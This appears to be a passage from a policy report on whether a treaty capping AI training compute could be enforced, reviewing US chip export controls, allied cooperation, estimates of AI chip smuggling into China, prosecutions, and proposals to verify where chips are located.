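Chip denial would probably meet the same political resistance as nuclear export controls. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that developing countries regularly accuse exporters of denying them technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles them to use peacefully. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on the subject in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with growing support. China, itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, submitted all three.

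## Whether the states that supply chips would hold together

Several of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's failures began with a member that wanted to make a sale or please a partner. Chip suppliers would face the same temptation under a compute-cap treaty. American policy since October 2022 shows how one supplier state has dealt with that temptation and how hard it has been to persuade the others to follow.

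### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the United States banned sales of high-end AI chips to anyone in China. Nvidia responded by selling slightly slower chips there. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, concluded that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The bureau restricted them too, but only after a year. DeepSeek trained R1 on one of them, the H800.

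| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bans sales to China of high-end AI chips and many tools for making advanced chips | Tighter |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands require licences for more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The United States restricts more chips, including the slower ones Nvidia was selling to China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more companies | Tighter |
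| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The United States halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The United States abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | The United States starts considering H200 licences case by case | Looser |
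| November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries | Tighter |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as expanding progressively, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description, but the pauses matter a good deal for a compute cap, because a non-signatory state keeps any chips it buys during them.

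The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to what a treaty would need, because it covered countries with no chip industry of their own. It would have left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, limited how many chips most other countries could import, and kept China under embargo. It would also have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chip companies and friendly governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026.

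Many small importing countries are friends and good customers of the supplier states, so refusing them chips is politically harder than refusing a rival. They should otherwise be the easiest countries to deny, since they can't make their own chips.

### How Washington came to earn money from the sales

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just within the limits on sales to China. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

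The H200 is a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The rule that followed in January ended the presumption of denial for chips scoring below 21,000 on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800. The buyer had to screen its customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips before export.

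The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the presumption of denial still applied to the same chips if they were shipped to China from any country other than the United States. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they had to pass through the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington raised its import tariff on chips of the same performance at the same time. This detour therefore let the government collect its 25%.

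Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Nothing shows that the fee caused this pressure. Still, a government that takes a share of each licensed sale has a reason to license more, and a cap treaty would be safer if it forbade members to take one.

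The American and Dutch governments have both blocked sales of their countries' best products to China while allowing sales of the next best. Washington has given way on some chips but kept the presumption of denial for Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. The Dutch toolmaker ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it sells many older chipmaking machines there.

Selling last year's technology makes sense for a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because the seller keeps its lead. But it doesn't work for enforcing a fixed cap, because an H200 computes as fast as an H100, and even a small cluster of either could exceed the MIRI draft's limit.

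### What China bought

China bought far fewer licensed chips than Washington was willing to sell. When the January rule came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, believed China was "rejecting" the H200. In July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the bureau had licensed a growing number of buyers.

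Beijing was holding up deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing allowed the first ones in during August, for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia.

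Stan reported in September that licensed H200s were still not shipping, but Nvidia's accounts show that some were. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $31,000 a chip, the price of an H100 in the MIRI draft, that would be about 77,000 chips, or less than 4% of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours.

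Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just stepped down, partly over a relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Huang has since returned.

When the United States relaxed its chip controls, China gained less computing power than it could have, mainly because Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers. A treaty could not count on other non-signatories to hold back in the same way, because a country with no chipmakers to protect would probably have bought its full allowance as soon as the licences arrived.

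### How Washington reaches goods made abroad

The United States doesn't make every important input, so its controls depend on companies in other countries. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said the rules had to ensure China couldn't "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

The United States' main legal tool for stopping companies in other countries from supplying chips is the foreign direct product rule. It extends American export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or were made with equipment that is. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks penalties and the loss of its own American supplies. In 2020, the United States used a version of the rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although Huawei was one of its largest customers and Taiwan had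 made no such rule.

The bureau extended the rule again in December 2024. It now covers certain foreign chipmaking tools that contain any chip of American origin, and a chip counts as American if American machines helped to make it. CSIS concludes that this describes effectively every chip. A Dutch company might therefore need Washington's permission to sell a machine to China because it contains a simple controller chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American equipment.

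The bureau used this power unevenly. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the December 2024 rules offered exemptions to countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted similar controls. Companies in those countries would answer to their own governments, provided those governments had refused the same sales.

The foreign direct product rule would be very useful to a treaty that included the United States, because it could restrain companies in supplier states that hadn't joined. But it works only while those companies depend on American technology, and a company that expects more American restrictions has a reason to replace its American parts, much as Chinese chipmakers have done. A president can also relax the rule, since it is national. When the US government allowed H200 sales, it did not have to ask Taiwan, the Netherlands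 or South Korea.

### What allies can do under their own laws

Allied governments can usually restrict particular products. In June 2023, the Netherlands required export licences for more chipmaking tools under an article of EU export law that lets member states act for reasons of public security. Japan added 23 types of tool to its export controls that year under a law first passed in 1949.

Allies have much less power beyond that, according to CSIS. None has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and only Taiwan has even partial controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole. The United States can also blacklist individual companies, but EU countries have to use sanctions laws to do this, and Japan's list covers only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allies also generally lack anything like the October 2022 US rule that requires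 US citizens and companies to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips, even when no American goods are involved.

Most allied export control systems grew out of agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Members add products to its list only by consensus, usually once a year, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. An addition can take up to three years. The arrangement's terms also rule out targeting any state or group of states, so it could not support an embargo on non-signatories. A cap treaty would need its own list, a faster way to change it, and a requirement that members pass the necessary laws.

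Legal powers explain only part of the gap between Washington and its allies. CSIS also blames weak enforcement and unwillingness. An ally that restricts sales to China can expect retaliation, and new laws would not make that retaliation less harmful. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with American controls.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would press allies harder. It would give the US government 150 days to judge whether allies had adopted comparable controls on chipmaking tools and their maintenance. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

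The Netherlands has the most to lose, because China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

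A treaty would meet that objection, because its members would have agreed to the controls, but it would not replace the $9 billion. The Dutch government mentions both concerns, and it is hard to tell how much each one matters to it.

Lawmakers softened the bill during negotiations. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would allow it with American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would still block sales of several advanced tools that China can buy now.

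Congressional leaders have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips. One would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other would require companies to track exported chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior Republican released the full text on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote within days.

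Neither chamber had yet voted on that text, and late changes are possible. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous defence bill. If Congress passes the new measures, presidents will find it harder to trade away the controls. But the Blackwell ban would last only a year and a half, and a cap treaty would have to last much longer.

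### If a supplier state stayed outside

So far, the United States has dealt with allies that accept some controls but argue about how far they should go. It has not had to enforce its rules against a supplier state that rejected the whole policy and sold freely to countries under embargo. Treaty members might face such a state if Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea declined to join.

Each supplier state would have reasons to leave the agreement. ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC would all lose business under a strict cap, because members would need fewer new chips. Taiwan would be in an especially awkward position, because many Taiwanese regard the world's dependence on TSMC as a "silicon shield" that makes other countries more likely to defend the island against China. A treaty that limited chip production could weaken that protection, and the MIRI draft would also give Beijing a veto over sales.

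A lone holdout could do very different amounts of damage, depending on what it makes. Members could also withhold different things in return.

| Supplier outside the treaty | What it could sell to other outsiders | What members could withhold from it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished processors, immediately | High-bandwidth memory, lithography machines and their maintenance, American design software |
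| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which help only a country with chip factories | German optics and lasers, American components |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which helps only a country that can get processors | Lithography machines and their maintenance, American tools |

No supplier state makes an AI chip by itself. If South Korea and the United States joined without Taiwan, TSMC could still make processors but would run short of the memory they need. If the Netherlands stayed out, members could pressure ASML through its key German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. The industry's concentration helps members because outsiders have few places to buy chips and each supplier depends on the others.

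A supplier state that refuses to join is most dangerous if it can sell to an outsider that already has the other things needed to make chips. China has factories, engineers and some memory production, but it can't buy the best lithography machines. If China were a member, a Dutch refusal to join would matter little, because no other outsider could do much with the machines for years. If China were also outside, each could supply much of what the other lacked. If Taiwan refused to join, even a small importing country could benefit, because it could buy finished chips.

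Members would also hurt themselves by acting against a holdout. If they cut off TSMC's supplies, most of their own AI chips would stop arriving too. Today that would do members so much harm that Taiwan might reasonably doubt they would go through with it. The threat would be more believable under a strict cap, because members would have agreed to buy fewer AI chips and might even have stopped production altogether, as Scher and colleagues suggest they could. But members would still want the chips TSMC makes for phones, cars and many other products.

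A treaty could avoid the problem by taking effect only after certain named suppliers had joined. Barrett's minimum participation clause works on the same principle. But each named state would then have a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it before it takes effect, and some still have not. A shorter list would be safer. Taiwan probably has to be on it. Members might manage without South Korea for a time because Micron, an American company, also makes high-bandwidth memory.

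### Whether fear of catastrophe would make members firmer

Supporters of a cap can reply that this record is weak evidence of how treaty members would behave. The United States used its controls to stay ahead of China and, at times, to bargain with. It relaxed them for money, market share and better relations with Beijing. Huang argued in April 2026 that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. This argument makes sense if the main danger is losing customers to Huawei, but much less sense if the buyer might use the chips to cause human extinction.

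This argument has some merit. Washington wanted to keep a lead and could sell the H200 without giving up that aim, so the sale doesn't show that it would abandon an aim it took more seriously. The Dutch have objected to controls that another country designed for its own benefit and would impose on them. They might accept the same restrictions if every country, including the United States, had limited its own training.

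The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group feared nuclear war, and some of them still bent the rules for India and Pakistan. Each government could tell itself that one more sale added little to the danger. A chip supplier could reason the same way, especially if it doubted MIRI's view of superintelligence. Fear might also fade if the treaty worked and no disaster occurred.

A cap would also make refusing outsiders more expensive than it is now. While demand exceeds supply, a chip company that turns away one buyer can sell to another, but a cap would reduce demand from the remaining buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive at the time, said that overall revenue would not suffer because other customers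 were waiting for its newer chips.

A strict cap on members' compute could make it more expensive for suppliers to refuse chips to non-signatories. Suppose suppliers can make 5 million chips a year, members want 6 million and non-signatories want 1 million. Refusing non-signatories costs suppliers nothing, because members will buy every chip. If a strict cap then reduces members' demand to 2 million, non-signatories make up a third of the remaining market, and each chip refused to them is a lost sale. Chipmakers would lobby for exceptions just when the treaty most depended on their refusing to sell. Members could pay suppliers for some of the loss, as rich countries paid developing ones under the Montreal Protocol, but no published draft treaty specifies who would pay or how much.

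Members would probably keep withholding the most powerful chips, since the United States has done so for four years without believing that catastrophe was at stake. They would find it harder to keep refusing to sell older chips, which are cheaper, less alarming and easier to describe as civilian goods. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might still be enforceable if some of those chips were sold, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require suppliers to refuse chips that they have so far been willing to sell.

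## How many banned chips reach China

Even if every supplier refuses to sell chips to a non-signatory state, smugglers may still get them there. Nearly all the evidence on how often they succeed concerns China, which has been unable to buy the best AI chips legally since October 2022. Typically, a company in a third country buys the chips, says it will use them there, and sends them on to China. The trade can be estimated in large part because reselling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, so sellers can advertise and journalists can ask them what they have in stock.

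### From a few thousand chips to several hundred thousand

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early estimate in October 2023. They guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). Most smugglers seemed to be independent entrepreneurs, but Fist and Grunewald expected larger, better organised operations to follow as AI became more important to the Chinese state.

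In June 2025, CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 banned chips reached China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and two brokers may be advertising the same servers.

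The newest full estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and is 90% confident that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It compares its figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, whose count of China's computing power appears in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Brackets in the table show 90% ranges.

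| Year | Estimate by | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CNAS | Hundreds, perhaps a few thousand | Not estimated |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

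Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is harder to interpret because the 2023 figure was a guess made when journalists had reported very little about smuggling.

American policy probably contributed to the growth in smuggling. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, buyers lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times investigation that found smugglers sold over $1 billion of banned chips in China between then and July. A stricter embargo can therefore increase smuggling, because it gives buyers who used to buy legally a reason to pay smugglers.

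### Two ways of counting

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many banned chips reached China. In one, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, reduced the sum to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, and then scaled it up for cases nobody had noticed. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the sellers' side, using a method from CNAS. This multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a broker. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. If 75 sellers each moved 1,600 chips a year, they would move 120,000 in total. If that were 82% of the trade, the whole trade would be about 146,000 chips a year. But 1,600 is only a middling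 value in Epoch AI's range, which runs from about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Its median estimate by this method is about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

The two results are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on many of the same newspaper investigations, and some cases count towards both. The estimates in the table aren't independent either, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model.

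Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, that would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

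The gap might also have innocent causes. Two countries' trade figures often disagree, as they did for chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and servers don't always contain banned chips. If the gap does reflect smuggling, it probably includes many of the chips already counted in Epoch AI's total.

### The share of China's computing power

According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its figures imply that China had legally bought or domestically made chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. On that basis, the smuggled share could be anywhere from a fifth to well over half.

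ChinaTalk reports a larger total for China, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, because Zakaria also counted computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. A colleague estimated that China's AI companies need 2.8 million, but acknowledged a good deal of guesswork. Zakaria estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, about a sixth of the 2.7 million. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 30% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for running models.

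Smuggling on this scale has given China much more computing power than the controls were meant to allow, though far less than open access to the market would. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as the American company xAI had. A government trying to stay ahead of China might accept this much smuggling, but it would be too much for treaty members trying to enforce a low cap.

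### The American prosecutions

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, which passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, but notes that the indictment specifically describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025.

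On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced a revised indictment, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese national who allegedly used front companies to hide who was ordering servers. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the buyers allegedly included customers tied to the Chinese military, and that American inspectors were shown fake servers after the real ones were gone. Another defendant, Yih-Shyan Wally Liaw, is awaiting trial.

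Federal agents made another arrest on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers containing American graphics processors to China.

Courts have yet to test most of these allegations. A much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, has led to a plea deal, and 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China in that case. Epoch AI's list also includes about 1,600 H100-equivalents linked to ALX Solutions and 400 older A100 chips linked to Janford Realtor.

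Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears in the new Supermicro indictment and is also under investigation. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found about 86,000. Some or all of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treated them as separate cases, but the December indictment connects them, so the list may count some chips twice. If every missing Megaspeed chip had come through the Supermicro scheme, the total would fall to about 171,000.

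### What the known cases say about the rest

To estimate the total from known cases, an analyst has to guess what share of smuggling has been detected. Suppose known cases account for 150,000 H100-equivalents in China. The total would be 1.5 million if investigators and journalists had found a tenth of the trade, 600,000 if they had found a quarter, and about 190,000 if they had found four-fifths.

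Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible, with a median of about 25%. It bases this partly on research suggesting that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. These crimes seem better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip sales leave invoices and customs forms. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they can also use those records to uncover earlier shipments.

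Known smuggling cases aren't a representative sample, because a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts more attention than a trader with a few dozen chips. The current evidence doesn't show how much of the trade small traders carry. If they carry much of it, investigators could break up every large network and still miss a good part of the trade. If large networks carry nearly all of it, the recent arrests may have reduced smuggling considerably.

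A rise in prosecutions might reflect more investigators or better tips rather than more smuggling. Charges can also become public long after a shipment, so the cases announced in 2026 mostly involve shipments from earlier years. Epoch AI declined to predict how much smuggling there would be in 2026 because the United States had relaxed some controls and several large operations had been disrupted.

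### Huang's change of position

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained for years that smugglers were not diverting the company's most advanced chips to China, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026), which summarises reporting by NPR. In June 2026, Huang told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled chips were unworkable, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*. Buyers evidently disagree, since Epoch AI notes that they may pay one and a half to two times the normal price for smuggled chips.

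On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

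The testimony confirms that chips are being smuggled, which the prosecutions had already made hard to deny, but not how many. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire (2026), a fellow at CFR who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, writes that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got evasive answers. Huang said he probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. McGuire wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. That count would narrow the estimates more than further modelling would.

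### More staff and better-informed sellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on chips and thousands of other products. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reported that the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were allegedly worth more than twelve times that budget. In April 2026, a Bloomberg article featured in CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) still described staff shortages at the bureau.

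Hiring more people is probably one of the best remedies, because every other remedy produces tips that somebody has to follow up, often in another country. The bureau's workload is also growing, because exporters now need licences to send top chips to five more countries.

Chip sellers could be required to do more of the checking themselves, just as banks must find out who their customers are and where their money comes from. Such checks might have raised doubts about Megaspeed. McGuire, drawing on a New York Times investigation, writes that Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying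 it.

A duty to know the customer therefore has to cover resellers as well as Nvidia, and apply to each later sale of the chips. McGuire also warns against leaving enforcement to private companies. A seller who questions buyers closely may lose orders to one who asks less, unless the penalty for failing to check is large.

Nvidia has recently become stricter about supplying "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia wants to know who will use its chips before it allocates any to a neocloud. It might be less strict if it had unsold chips.

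Better records would help both the sellers and the bureau. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors, require them to use approved shipping companies and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would go further by recording who holds each chip. But a registry contains only what owners report, and an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler will presumably keep reporting them as present, so someone has to check that the chips are still there.

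### Chips that report their location

One way to check a chip's location is to query the chip itself. In the most promising method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other device can reply in its place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 100 kilometres from the server.

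A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Several servers can narrow down the area, but not to a particular building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 20 miles at best, citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore.

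IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software for verifying where chips are looked feasible and relatively cheap. It recommended combining the software with a central registry of where each chip should be, which could be compared with the rough location inferred from the chip's reply to a location check.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods and preferred timed questions, backed by physical inspections when something looked wrong. They concluded that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But they think supporters of such systems have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. To avoid conflicts of interest, they would have a certified third party, rather than the chip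 companies, run the servers.

The system produces leads but doesn't recover chips. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off, and an inspector has to find out which. The inspector needs permission to enter the building, and the Supermicro allegations suggest that inspectors can be deceived during a visit. They would be harder to fool if they checked each chip's secret key rather than only counting the servers in the room.

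Location matters because once a chip has physically left for China, it is beyond the reach of any later rule on its use. But critics object that location reveals little about how a chip is used, which is a good argument against relying on location alone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China.

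### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making some of this compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is the chip-tracking measure now attached to the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad that could reliably show whether anyone had diverted them. As first introduced, the bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

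The bill largely lets the department choose the mechanism. The department could require timed questions or accept periodic audits instead. Laiba Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for this reason. The objection seems right, and the department could address it in its regulations.

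Nvidia and its trade group have given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that of course they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing.

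On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the defence package, which still awaits a vote.

Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is fewer chips than Megaspeed alone imported. Customers have so far chosen whether to take part, and a smuggler would not choose to. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software to verify where their chips are, but it gave no start date.

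American authorities have also secretly placed location devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a particular smuggling network, but they don't track every chip. Neither the devices nor the Chip Security Act would affect the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that are probably already in China.

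### How a treaty coalition would differ

The United States has been trying, largely by itself, to stop smuggling through countries that mostly don't share its aim. Treaty members would have promised to help. Malaysian and Singaporean customs officers could inspect outgoing servers, and members could compare trade records every month instead of leaving researchers to discover a $3 billion gap later. If China were a member, it would also have to ban the resale it now permits, and sellers could no longer advertise.

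Members would also learn sooner when chips went missing. Under the MIRI draft, any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, and owners would need approval to move its chips. If 50,000 chips did not arrive at their declared address, inspectors should notice within weeks. The question of whether Megaspeed's chips had gone missing could stay open for years because no one had a duty to account for them.

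But members would have more borders to watch. Enforcement now focuses on one destination and a few transit countries, while a treaty with thirty outsiders would have thirty destinations. Because the MIRI draft presumes approval for sales between members, smugglers could also look for the member with the weakest customs service. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had this problem with South Africa, a member that failed to enforce its controls against Khan's network.

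A successful embargo would also make each smuggled chip worth more. Suppose a smuggler buys chips at the normal price and loses whatever customs officers seize. If the smuggler can resell at one and a half times the normal price, the business breaks even when officers seize a third of the chips. At double the price, they would have to seize half, and at five times the price, four-fifths. Fines and prison sentences lower these thresholds, but a smuggler can still absorb more losses as chips become scarcer outside the treaty.

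High prices would discourage private companies from buying, but perhaps not a government that wanted one large training run badly enough. Such a government could also give smugglers money, diplomatic cover and false documents. Many of the sellers in the Chinese trade have been ordinary brokers looking for a profit.

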